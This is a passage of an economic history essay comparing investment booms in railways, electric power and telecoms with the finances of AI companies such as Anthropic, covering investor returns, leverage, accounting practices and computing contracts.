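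Campbell and Turner also looked for signs that railway insiders had cheated other investors. The accounting scholar Bryer had argued that wealthy Londoners, with help from the government, deliberately swindled middle-class investors in the provinces. McCartney and Arnold (2003), in *The railway mania of 1845‐1847*, describe this theory as a fundamental challenge to the usual view that the market was irrational. But directors of established railways themselves supplied 15.3% of the money subscribed to new lines. Members of the committees that promoted new lines also invested their own money, and they tended to back railways that did worse in the long run.

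The lists have two weaknesses as evidence. The 1846 list leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, ten times what Charlotte Brontë's family lived on in a year. (The 1845 list has no limit and shows a similar pattern.) Both lists also record only the first subscribers, many of whom may have sold to less experienced people. The Great Western Railway's shareholder records give this concern some support. People who bought between 1843 and 1848 and still held their shares in 1848 had probably lost money, and women and inexperienced investors were more likely to be among them.

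Odlyzko lists the naturalist Charles Darwin and the economist John Stuart Mill among the investors, and he thinks almost everyone shared the same false belief about railway traffic. His argument therefore applies to experienced investors as well as amateurs. Campbell and Turner show who the investors were, but not whether their forecasts were reasonable.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, disagrees with Odlyzko more directly. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the share prices of railways with those of other large companies, such as banks, docks and canals. When he accounted only for current dividends and risk, railway shares were significantly more expensive in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the method. When he also accounted for later dividend growth, the difference disappeared in every week. He concludes that there was no bubble in the economist's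 sense.

This test is less damaging to Odlyzko's case than it first appears. It covers only railways that were already running in 1843, so it cannot show whether investors were right to pay for thousands of miles of new track. It also uses dividend changes that actually happened, which investors at the time could only guess at. In *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) later found that investors had predicted dividends well over the short term but not over the longer term. The longer term mattered more in deciding whether to build a railway, so on that question the evidence favours Odlyzko, even though most of the money came from people who knew something about business.

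### What investors got back, and who gained

From July 1845 to October 1849, the best-known index of British railway share prices fell from 167.9 to 60.5, a drop of 64%. Dividends fell later than share prices. The established lines paid an average of 4.3% in early 1843 and 7.2% in July 1847, then only 2.9% by the end of 1850. Brontë held shares in one of Hudson's lines, the York and North Midland. The shares cost £50 when first issued, were once worth £120, and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

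Some people did well. Subscribers to new lines could sell at a profit as soon as trading began, and an investment guide of the time told readers to expect a gain of 100% on the first day. Older companies paid generously for many of the new lines they took over. Investors who lent money to railways, or bought preference shares (which paid a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders received anything), also made a profit in most cases. Ordinary shareholders bore the cost of these deals. Landowners had once fought the railways, but a nearby line raised the value of their property.

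The public gained a national network. Track open for traffic grew from 2,044 miles in 1843 to 10,433 in 1860, and yearly revenue rose almost sixfold. The Economist wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the country mechanically but that "commercially, they are great failures". Some track duplicated other lines, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because the planners would have shared the same mistaken ideas about demand.

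By the early 1860s, the more successful companies were making the profits that investors had hoped for in the 1840s, but these lasted only until the 1870s. Investors also funded another mania in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). The technology worked, and companies mostly managed to raise the money to build it, but the forecasts of what each new mile would earn were too high, and shareholders bore the shortfall.

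### The American boom and the panic of 1873

American railways often ran through country where few people lived, so there was little existing traffic to count. Their promoters expected the railways to bring settlers who would use them. To encourage the promoters, Congress gave railways about 130 million acres of public land between 1850 and 1871, usually in alternate square-mile blocks on either side of the track. A company could sell this land to farmers or offer it as security for loans. For the first railway to the Pacific, finished in 1869, the government also lent between $16,000 and $48,000 for each mile built, depending on the terrain.

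From the end of the Civil War in 1865 to 1873, the American network doubled from about 35,000 miles to 70,000. Companies paid for much of this by selling bonds, many to investors in Europe. A British railway that earned too little could cut its dividend and carry on, which is one reason few went bankrupt after 1845. An American railway had to pay the interest on its bonds however little it earned, and a half-built line earned almost nothing.

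Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker, became famous during the Civil War by selling government bonds to ordinary people. Around 1870 he agreed to sell $100 million of bonds for the Northern Pacific, which planned a railway from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The bonds paid 7.3% interest, and Congress had promised the company tens of millions of acres of land. But the land was worth little until settlers came, and few would come until the trains ran. The bonds sold too slowly to cover the cost of building, so Cooke's bank lent its depositors' money to the railway.

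After a stock market crash in Vienna in May 1873, European investors became less willing to buy American bonds. Cooke's bank ran out of cash and closed on 18 September. Two days later the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Banks called in loans, and railways could no longer sell the new bonds they had relied on to keep building and sometimes to pay interest on old ones. Companies built more than 7,000 miles of track in 1872 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

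The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, with its main line reaching only as far as Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota. Its bondholders had to exchange their bonds for shares, though some took land instead and turned it into large wheat farms. Insiders at other railways had already made money from construction. The Union Pacific built the eastern half of the first line to the Pacific. Its leading shareholders also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company they hired to build the line, and had it charge the railway far more than the work cost.

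Railways had overbuilt somewhat, but their financing failed before anyone could find out how much traffic many of the lines would carry. They had promised fixed payments that began years before the revenue did, and had assumed they could always borrow again. Demand for railways recovered, and by 1880 the United States had about 93,000 miles of track. The reorganised Northern Pacific reached the Pacific coast in 1883, ten years after Cooke's bank closed.

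## Electric power, 1880s to 1930s

Railways sold transport, while electricity could light a shop, pull a streetcar, drive a loom or heat an iron. That makes it the closest earlier case of a technology that almost every industry could use. Its builders might have expected such a wide market to make them very rich.

Thomas Edison opened the first central power station in the United States at Pearl Street, New York, in September 1882. Its first customers included Drexel Morgan, the firm of his backer J. P. Morgan, which lit 106 lamps. At the time, most electricity came from generators that served a single building, often from the basement. Edison's stations could supply only customers within about a mile, because his low-voltage current lost too much power in longer wires.

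Cudahy and Henderson (2005), in *From Insull to Enron*, follow the industry through the career of Samuel Insull, who came from England to be Edison's secretary. He later ran manufacturing and sales at Edison's factory in Schenectady, where the workforce grew from 200 to 6,000 in six years. In 1892 he left to run Chicago Edison, one of about thirty small power companies in the city. Insull recalled that making equipment then seemed more profitable than supplying power. A power company needed far more capital, and financiers were not yet confident that it would last.

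### Why more customers made power cheaper

A power company needs enough generators and wires to meet peak demand, and it pays for them whether or not they are running. These fixed costs were much larger than the cost of fuel. For example, a hypothetical station that can supply 1,000 kilowatts has fixed costs of $100,000 a year and spends 1 cent on fuel per kilowatt-hour (the energy a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour). If its customers want only evening light, equal to four hours a day at full output, it sells 1.46 million kilowatt-hours a year. Each kilowatt-hour costs 7.8 cents, of which 6.8 cents are fixed costs. If streetcars also use the station's full output for eight hours during the day, sales triple and the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 3.3 cents.

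On a trip to Brighton in 1894, Insull learned about a meter that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total use. The meter let him charge separately for each and see which customers used power when his generators would otherwise have been idle. In 1902 he agreed to supply one of Chicago's elevated railways, and by 1908 streetcars and elevated trains made up two-thirds of his load.

Engineering cut costs further. Larger generators produced each kilowatt-hour more cheaply, and high-voltage alternating current, converted for customers at local substations, let one station serve a whole city. Chicago Edison's price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909. Lower prices brought more customers and more uses, which paid for still larger generators. Insull's Chicago customers more than doubled their average electricity use between 1915 and 1925, as they bought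 irons, vacuum cleaners and washing machines.

Selling to everyone gave Insull volume and steady demand, but he could not charge customers what electricity was worth to them. A railway or a large hotel could generate its own, so he had to charge less than that would cost.

### A monopoly with a limit on profit

Insull thought competition wasted money, because rival companies built duplicate wires and generators and investors in the weaker ones lost almost everything. He bought his competitors in Chicago. When local politicians created a company with a fifty-year licence, hoping he would pay to be rid of it, they found that he already held exclusive rights to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment. He bought the new company and its licence for $50,000.

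In 1898 Samuel Insull proposed a bargain to the electric industry. Each area would have a single power company, and a state commission would set its prices to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit. Few of his colleagues liked the idea, but they changed their minds as cities built their own power plants. The number of these plants grew from 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 ten years later. Wisconsin put its electric companies under a state commission in 1907, and within a few years more than thirty states had passed laws to regulate utilities.

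Suppose a utility has invested $100 million and the commission allows it a return of 8%. If running costs are $12 million a year, the commission sets prices that should bring in $20 million, which leaves $8 million of profit. If the company's engineers then cut running costs by $2 million a year, the commission can lower prices until revenue is $18 million and profit is $8 million again. The company can permanently raise its profit only by investing more. A commission that did this perfectly would leave the company none of the extra profit that Nordhaus measured.

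### Why factories took decades to gain

Factories could have been the largest market. They began using electric motors in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), but around 1900 motors still supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The economic historian Paul David (1990) estimates that they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, which generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He studied this delay because computers also seemed to be doing little for productivity in the 1980s.

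Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each factory floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and if one broke, the whole room stopped. Early electric factories replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft.

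The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a company could put up a lighter, single-storey building and place the machines in the order the work required. Materials moved faster, and workers could change one section without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable before the 1920s. An old factory was worth keeping if it covered its running costs, but a new one had to save enough to pay for the whole building. The inflation-adjusted price of electricity from power companies also did not fall sharply until about 1914 to 1917.

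For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with about 5% fewer hours of work, according to Devine's figures.

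David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Industries that used more electric power also got more output from their buildings and machines, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of motors from the effects of assembly lines and other changes at the same time.

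Most of this gain went to people outside the power industry, because a utility received the same price for a kilowatt-hour whether or not the factory had been redesigned. The gain also came about forty years after Pearl Street opened, and investors put very little value on profit that far away. Power companies earned revenue sooner by selling electricity first for lighting and then for streetcars, and each use helped pay for the next.

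### Insull's pyramid of companies

In 1912 Insull set up Middle West Utilities, a holding company (a company that owns shares in other companies), to buy power companies outside Chicago. It could raise money more cheaply than a small-town utility and lend out its engineers. State commissions regulated the utilities but not the holding companies that owned them.

Holding companies could also get round the limit on profit by borrowing. For example, the utility with $100 million of assets and $8 million of profit might raise 60% of its money from bonds and preference shares that pay 6%. A holding company then buys all the utility's ordinary shares, borrowing 60% of the price at 6%, and a second holding company buys the first one's ordinary shares in the same way.

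| Company | Assets | Bonds and preference shares | Ordinary shares | Yearly profit for ordinary shareholders | The same after revenue falls 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $4.4 million (11%) | $3.2 million (8%) |
| First holding company | $40 million | $24 million | $16 million | $3.0 million (18.5%) | $1.8 million (11%) |
| Top holding company | $16 million | $9.6 million | $6.4 million | $2.4 million (37%) | $1.2 million (18.5%) |

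Whoever controls the top holding company's $6.4 million of shares controls $100 million of power plants, and the plants' 8% return becomes a 37% return on those shares. But if the utility's revenue falls from $20 million to $18.8 million and its costs stay the same, the top company's profit halves. If the utility's own profit falls by 30%, the top company's shareholders get nothing, even though the utility can still pay all its lenders. Real holding companies could absorb smaller losses than in this example because they bid against one another and often overpaid for utilities.

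By one estimate, Insull controlled at least $500 million of assets in 1930 with about $27 million of capital, though estimates vary widely. He raised much of the rest from small investors, including his customers and employees. The number of people in Illinois who owned utility shares or bonds rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Sellers told buyers that if the light was on, their money was safe. In the late 1920s, when a reporter asked Insull what would happen if revenues fell, he called a disastrous slump "practically inconceivable".

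After the financier Cyrus Eaton quietly bought large blocks of shares in Insull's companies, Insull created two more holding companies at the top of the pyramid in 1928 and 1929 to keep control. In 1930 he bought Eaton out for $56 million. Chicago banks could not lend him the whole amount, so he borrowed $20 million in New York and offered shares in the two top companies as security. After the 1929 crash, he had also promised President Hoover $200 million of new construction, which he had to finance largely with debt.

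During the Depression, American manufacturers' revenue fell by 63%, but electric utilities' revenue fell by only 6%. The 6% drop was enough to bring Insull down, because his two top companies sat above six layers of others. Share prices dropped sharply after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and by the end of the year he had pledged everything those two companies owned. The New York banks took control and brought in the accountants Arthur Andersen, who changed how Middle West accounted for depreciation. Under the new method, the company was insolvent and had never made money. Insull's biographer, Forrest McDonald, thinks this gave the bankers an excuse to do as they liked. Insull resigned from all his posts in June 1932. Juries acquitted him of fraud and embezzlement, and a judge threw out a third case.

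Cudahy and Henderson write that the collapse "wiped out" the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. They also cite Arthur Taylor, who followed Insull's securities until the last reorganisation in 1946 and found that the public lost $638 million of the $2,647 million it had held, or 24.1%. Taylor's figure is a better guide to the total, but it is an average. Almost all the losses fell on people who owned securities in the holding companies and investment trusts, and some of them lost everything. People who had invested directly in the utilities lost very little.

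### The law of 1935, and who gained

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. It limited most holding companies that operated in several states to one connected system of power plants and wires. Holding companies also needed permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to issue securities or buy other utilities. The Act restricted loans and service contracts between companies in the same group because debt and inflated fees had helped keep customers' prices up, according to the SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995). The SEC had largely finished simplifying the industry by 1952. Three groups that had controlled about half the country's generating capacity became some forty-five smaller companies. Congress repealed the Act in 2005 (Encyclopedia.pub).

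Equipment makers did well early on, by Insull's account, and sold larger machines each time the utilities grew. Utilities gained a protected market where they could earn a steady return on a growing amount of capital. Chicago Edison was already paying an 8% dividend when Insull bought his largest rival in 1893. Users gained the most, through cheaper power and, in the 1920s, much more productive factories. By the end of Insull's career, private companies supplied about 70% of American households, although many rural areas still had poor service or none.

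### What this suggests about AGI

Electricity became useful to nearly everyone, but its sellers earned little more than a normal return on the plants they built. Competition from customers' own generators held prices down at first, and state commissions did so later. An AI company could face the same limits if its customers could switch suppliers, or if it became the only supplier and governments regulated it like a power company.

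The delay matters as well as the price, because a longer wait greatly reduced the expected profit in the worked estimate for AGI. AI may well spread faster than electric motors did. EconoFact reported in December 2025 that people and firms had adopted chatbots much faster than earlier kinds of computing, though it gave no figures. Chatbots run on computers that most offices already have, while factories had to install motors and new wiring.

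But companies can buy a technology early without reorganising work around it. EconoFact also cited studies by MIT Media Lab and McKinsey suggesting that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns from AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as the Taftville mill. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 shows that customers are buying, but not how many have redesigned their work. AGI might speed up the redesign by doing some of it, which an electric motor could not. Companies would still have to give up arrangements that worked, which most factory owners had found unprofitable before the 1920s.

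## Telecoms and the internet, 1996 to 2002

In the early 1990s most Americans bought local telephone service from a regulated monopoly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to competition, and new companies began raising money to build their own networks. Long-distance carriers were also building networks, because they expected internet traffic to fill as much cable as they could lay.

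The dot-com crash that followed involved two kinds of company. Telecom companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing, Qwest and Level 3 laid fibre-optic cable, which carries data as light through strands of glass, and many borrowed heavily to do it. Internet firms, or dot-coms, such as Amazon, eBay and Pets.com used those networks to sell things. They spent little on equipment and raised much of their early money by selling shares.

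### A growth rate that came from one company

In April, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, 1998), a US Commerce Department report, reported that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. The Associated Press attributed the claim to the government. At that rate, traffic grows about 12.5-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles once a year.

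Margherio and colleagues credited the estimate to UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest long-distance networks on the internet. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002) traced it to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. A telecom trade association traced it to a February 1997 WorldCom press release, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Analysts, journalists and two government agencies had therefore all repeated a figure from one company, which made its money by selling capacity.

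Two researchers at AT&T's laboratories, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), checked the claim within months in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*. They had little data because carriers kept their traffic figures private, so they estimated total traffic in several ways. About 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at the slow speeds of the time, would generate about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, which suggested a total of at least 2,000. The carrier MCI, which handled between 20% and 30% of long-distance internet traffic, reported 170 terabytes a week, which implied a national total of 2,500 to 3,700 a month. A third estimate, from the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, was about 4,000.

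Traffic through those exchange points had risen about 2.4-fold between mid-1996 and December 1997, whereas doubling every 100 days would have produced a rise of about 40-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that internet traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 together, and then returned to doubling each year. The government based its claim on data from no later than the end of 1996, so the claim reflected two exceptional years in which web browsers and flat-rate pricing had brought the public online.

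UUNet's executives may have meant their growth figure to describe the capacity of UUNet's own network, not traffic on the internet. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, writes that this is what they meant for most of the period from 1997 to 2001. WorldCom told Dreazen much the same and denied that it had meant to mislead anyone. But a network's capacity depends on what its owner decides to build, so other carriers that took the figure as a measure of demand were planning around UUNet's construction programme. In September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer was still telling The Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

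### What the companies built

Capital expenditure by listed telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Mark Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, calculated these totals from company accounts in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004). He estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in American spending on information technology in 2001.

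Overestimating traffic growth was only part of the problem. According to Dreazen, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks. If twelve companies each build enough capacity for a fifth of the traffic, together they build 240% of what is needed, even if they all forecast total traffic correctly.

In 2002 Dreazen reported in The Wall Street Journal that only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, a figure from the research firm TeleGeography. People still quote it, including the World Bank (2026) in its latest World Development Report. The figure is easy to misread because some fibre would have stayed dark even after careful planning. Digging the trench is expensive, so a sensible carrier buries more strands than it needs at first. Carriers argued in 2001 that only fibre with working electronics attached should count as supply.

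Some analysts at the time doubted that there was a general glut of fibre. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reports their view that routes between major cities were filling up, that few homes and offices had a fibre connection, and that the new carriers had failed because they pursued growth at any cost. Fibre over the last stretch to the customer was certainly scarce. In Seattle, running a few hundred feet of it from the street into a building could cost $200,000 or more, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Falling prices for connections made that cost harder to recover, so fibre under the street stayed unused even though nearby offices had no fibre connection.

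Prices are stronger evidence of oversupply than the 2.7%. Dreazen reports that the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% a year in 2001 and 2002. Traffic was doubling every year, so telecom companies' revenue from bandwidth would have fallen by 30% a year. If traffic had really grown 12.5-fold a year, revenue would have more than quadrupled despite the same fall in price.

### Bonds, and loans from suppliers

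The new carriers raised much of their money with high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Telecom companies issued about 15% of American high-yield bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000, according to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a self-published research note that compares the telecom and AI booms. Many of the borrowers had few customers yet, so lenders relied on their business plans.

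Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 12% to build a network. It owes $120 million of interest a year and spends another $50 million a year on running costs. Its first-year revenue of $250 million covers both. If traffic then doubles every year while prices fall by 65% a year, revenue drops to $175 million in the second year and $122.5 million in the third. After running costs, that leaves $72.5 million to pay $120 million of interest. Like the American railways of 1873, the carrier can then keep operating only if someone lends it more.

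Equipment makers also lent to their customers, a practice called vendor finance. Some AI suppliers do something similar today by funding the companies that buy from them. Suppose a manufacturer sells a carrier $100 million of switches that cost $60 million to make, and lends it the full price. The manufacturer reports $100 million of revenue and $40 million of profit before it has received any cash. It earns that profit if the carrier repays the loan, but loses $40 million if the carrier goes bankrupt and the manufacturer recovers only $20 million.

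*The Capex Cycle* puts the loans that Lucent had promised to customers at about $8.1 billion, Nortel's at $3.1 billion and Cisco's at $2.4 billion. It estimates the industry total in late 2000 at $25 billion to $33 billion. Customers did not necessarily borrow all of the money. The loans made demand for equipment look stronger than it was and exposed the manufacturers to some of their customers' risk.

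### Capacity swaps

Carriers often sold one another indefeasible rights of use, which let the buyer use part of a network for many years. If two carriers sold each other such rights at the same time for about the same price, the deal was a swap. Some swaps made sense, because a carrier with spare cable in one region might need a route in another. Qwest told Congress it had bought capacity abroad because that was quicker and cheaper than building there.

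Swaps could also inflate reported revenue. Suppose two carriers each sell the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million and exchange cheques on the same day. Neither gains any cash, but each records $100 million of revenue at once, while it treats the capacity it bought as an asset and charges the cost against income at $5 million a year. If the carriers had spread the revenue over 20 years as well, each would have reported an extra $5 million of revenue and $5 million of cost a year, and its profit would not have changed.

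Accounting rules let companies record revenue immediately from a sale of network capacity only in narrow cases. John Morrissey, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning Telecommunications Accounting Issues* (2002) that the buyer had to receive specific, identifiable capacity, such as a particular strand, along with nearly all the benefits and risks of owning it. New guidance in 1999 generally required the seller to transfer legal title as well. Companies that traded one productive asset for a similar one were supposed to record the exchange at the asset's existing book value, which produces no revenue. The same rule applied if they also exchanged cheques that had no economic purpose.

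*Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002) records the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearings on the two companies. The subcommittee's chairman, James Greenwood, said that Qwest had reported more than $1 billion from capacity sales in 2001 and that more than two-thirds of these were swaps. Qwest signed contracts that fixed the buyer's route so that it could record the revenue at once, but some of its staff made side agreements that let buyers change the route. Just before the hearing, Qwest announced that it would restate about $950 million.

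Global Crossing spread the revenue from swaps over time in its formal accounts but included nearly all of it in the "cash revenue" figure that it gave investors. That figure included $720 million from swaps in the first half of 2001. In June 2000, one of its sales executives had written that she worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". The company ended up with about $1 billion of capacity that it had bought but could not afford to connect to its network.

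Capacity sales were only 5.1% of Qwest's revenue in 2001, according to Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade*. They mattered because executives had promised investors a certain rate of growth, and a deal signed in the last days of a quarter could make up a shortfall. The swaps that Qwest restated began in mid-2000, after share prices had peaked. As with George Hudson's railway accounts, the false figures therefore cannot explain why investors had already put in so much money, though they may have kept some from leaving.

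### What investors lost and users gained

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 78%, from 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. It did not close above its old peak until April 2015. Worldwide, telecom shares lost about $4 trillion, according to Noam (2006), and the industry had run up more than $1 trillion of debt.

The World Bank counts 23 telecom bankruptcies. Global Crossing filed in January 2002, and nearly 10,000 of its employees then lost their jobs. Greenwood put the losses of Global Crossing's investors at $54 billion. WorldCom's filing in July 2002, with about $104 billion of assets on its books and $41 billion of debt, was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. WorldCom had recorded at least $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital expenditure. A company must subtract running costs from profit in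 the year it incurs them, but it can spread the cost of equipment over the years the equipment will last. Spread over ten years, $3.8 billion would reduce each year's profit by only $380 million.

Suppliers suffered as well. The world market for optical fibre halved in 2002 (Graydon, 2003, *Optical fiber market waits to rebound*). Nortel, once worth about $398 billion, went bankrupt in 2009. Cisco survived, but its shares fell about 89% and did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025.

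One of Level 3's founders recalled in IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) that the company had been spending about $110 million a week on its network. Its shares fell 95%, but a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million, which Level 3 used to buy weaker rivals. Dreazen noted that carriers that had shed their debts in bankruptcy could charge less than survivors still paying interest on theirs.

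Customers got much cheaper bandwidth. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Doms reports that American output per hour of work grew by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2003, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous two decades. He takes this as a sign that most businesses, other than the telecom companies and the dot-coms, had not wasted the money they spent on computers and networks in the late 1990s.

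Demand caught up with the cable, though slowly. If traffic had doubled each year from 2002, when 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use, it would have filled all of it in a little over five years. But engineers kept increasing the amount of data each strand could carry. The Seattle Times reported that better electronics would soon raise the capacity of installed fibre about 200-fold. IEEE ComSoc reports that much of the fibre sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming took up a good part of it in the early 2010s. Many of the people who had paid for the fibre no longer owned it by then.

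### The internet firms that survived

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, invested nearly $18 billion outside health care in 1998 and nearly $98 billion in 2000, according to Doms. Among the dot-coms, Pets.com and Furniture.com failed and eBay survived. Doms estimates that the dot-coms explain only a small part of the boom in equipment spending, perhaps 4.5% of the increase between 1999 and 2000. A failed dot-com therefore left much less for others to use than a bankrupt carrier did.

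The internet companies that survived benefited from the carriers' losses, because they and their customers could send data over networks that others had overpaid for. Amazon's sales rose from under $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997, but it did not make a full-year profit until 2003, when it earned $35 million. It first earned more than $10 billion in a year in 2018. Google made large profits sooner, earning about $400 million in 2004 and $8.5 billion in 2010. Google was private until 2004, so people who bought shares on the stock market at the peak could not have owned any of it.

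Investors who bought the leading companies of 2000 also generally did poorly. *The Capex Cycle* finds that, of the ten largest American companies at the peak, only Microsoft beat the S&P 500 over the next 25 years, and its shares spent about 14 of those years below their old high. Amazon's shareholders eventually made a great deal of money if they held on while the shares lost more than 90% of their value, but at a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of Amazon's profit in 2018 was worth about 18 cents in 2000.

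## Anthropic and OpenAI: what AGI companies earn, owe and promise investors

Investors in the telecoms boom had to take the carriers' word for how fast traffic was growing, and until recently outsiders had to rely on AI labs in a similar way to know what they earned. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. These are the first detailed public accounts from a leading American company whose only business is AI. Its main rival, OpenAI, filed for a share sale confidentially in June (Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*), so outsiders know its finances only from press reports.

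### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and most customers pay by usage. Financial Express reports that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than twice the total for those three years. The operating result in the table is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including computing and research.

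| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | −$7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | −$1.76 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | −$0.35 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | +$0.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | −$0.03 |

The first-quarter row is the half-year total minus the second quarter. American rules require annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not quarterly ones, so the 2026 figures are probably unaudited.

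Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter for two reasons. Customers needed more computing capacity than it had booked, so it bought another $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

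Anthropic's computing bill matters more in the long run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that it was about $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59 cents of every dollar of revenue. In the first half of the year it was about 55 cents.

Anthropic could also lose some of this revenue. Five customers brought in about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of the year, 48% came through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Amazon and Google, which sell competing models. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much it earns from developers who buy Claude's answers to train rival systems, a practice the company is trying to limit.

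### Why the reported loss was $104 billion

For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion but an operating loss of only about $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $100 with a note that its lender can swap for shares now worth $100. If the shares double in price, the note is worth $200 to the lender. Accounting rules may then require the company to record a debt of $200 and a loss of $100, even though it has paid nothing. A rising share price can therefore increase the company's reported loss. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears.

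Changes like this in the value of notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The charge doesn't use up the company's cash, but it reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of a more valuable company because the lenders got their shares at the old price. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half at plus $3.9 billion, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Nearly all of that balance came from investors, so it shows how willing people have been to fund Anthropic but is little evidence of how profitable the company will be.

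### $895 billion of contracts

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and roughly $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The rest is due as late as 2045. The largest sums go to Broadcom ($161 billion, for leased equipment), Google ($121 billion), Elon Musk's SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). Anthropic also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD. The $895 billion excludes both plans because their contracts don't yet fix an amount.

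Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted cloud capacity even if it doesn't use it. The SpaceX contract is an exception, since either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice (Mint). Under the other contracts, Anthropic is much like the railway shareholders who had to keep paying calls on their shares after they had changed their minds.

The payments due in the next year are about as large as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. It could meet them out of cash even if revenue stopped growing, but not for long. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030 it owes another $378 billion, or $116 billion a year. For those payments to take no larger a share of revenue than computing did in the third quarter, revenue would have to average about $197 billion a year over the period. Anthropic reportedly hopes for almost that much by the end of the decade, so the contracts it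 has signed depend on meeting its own target early.

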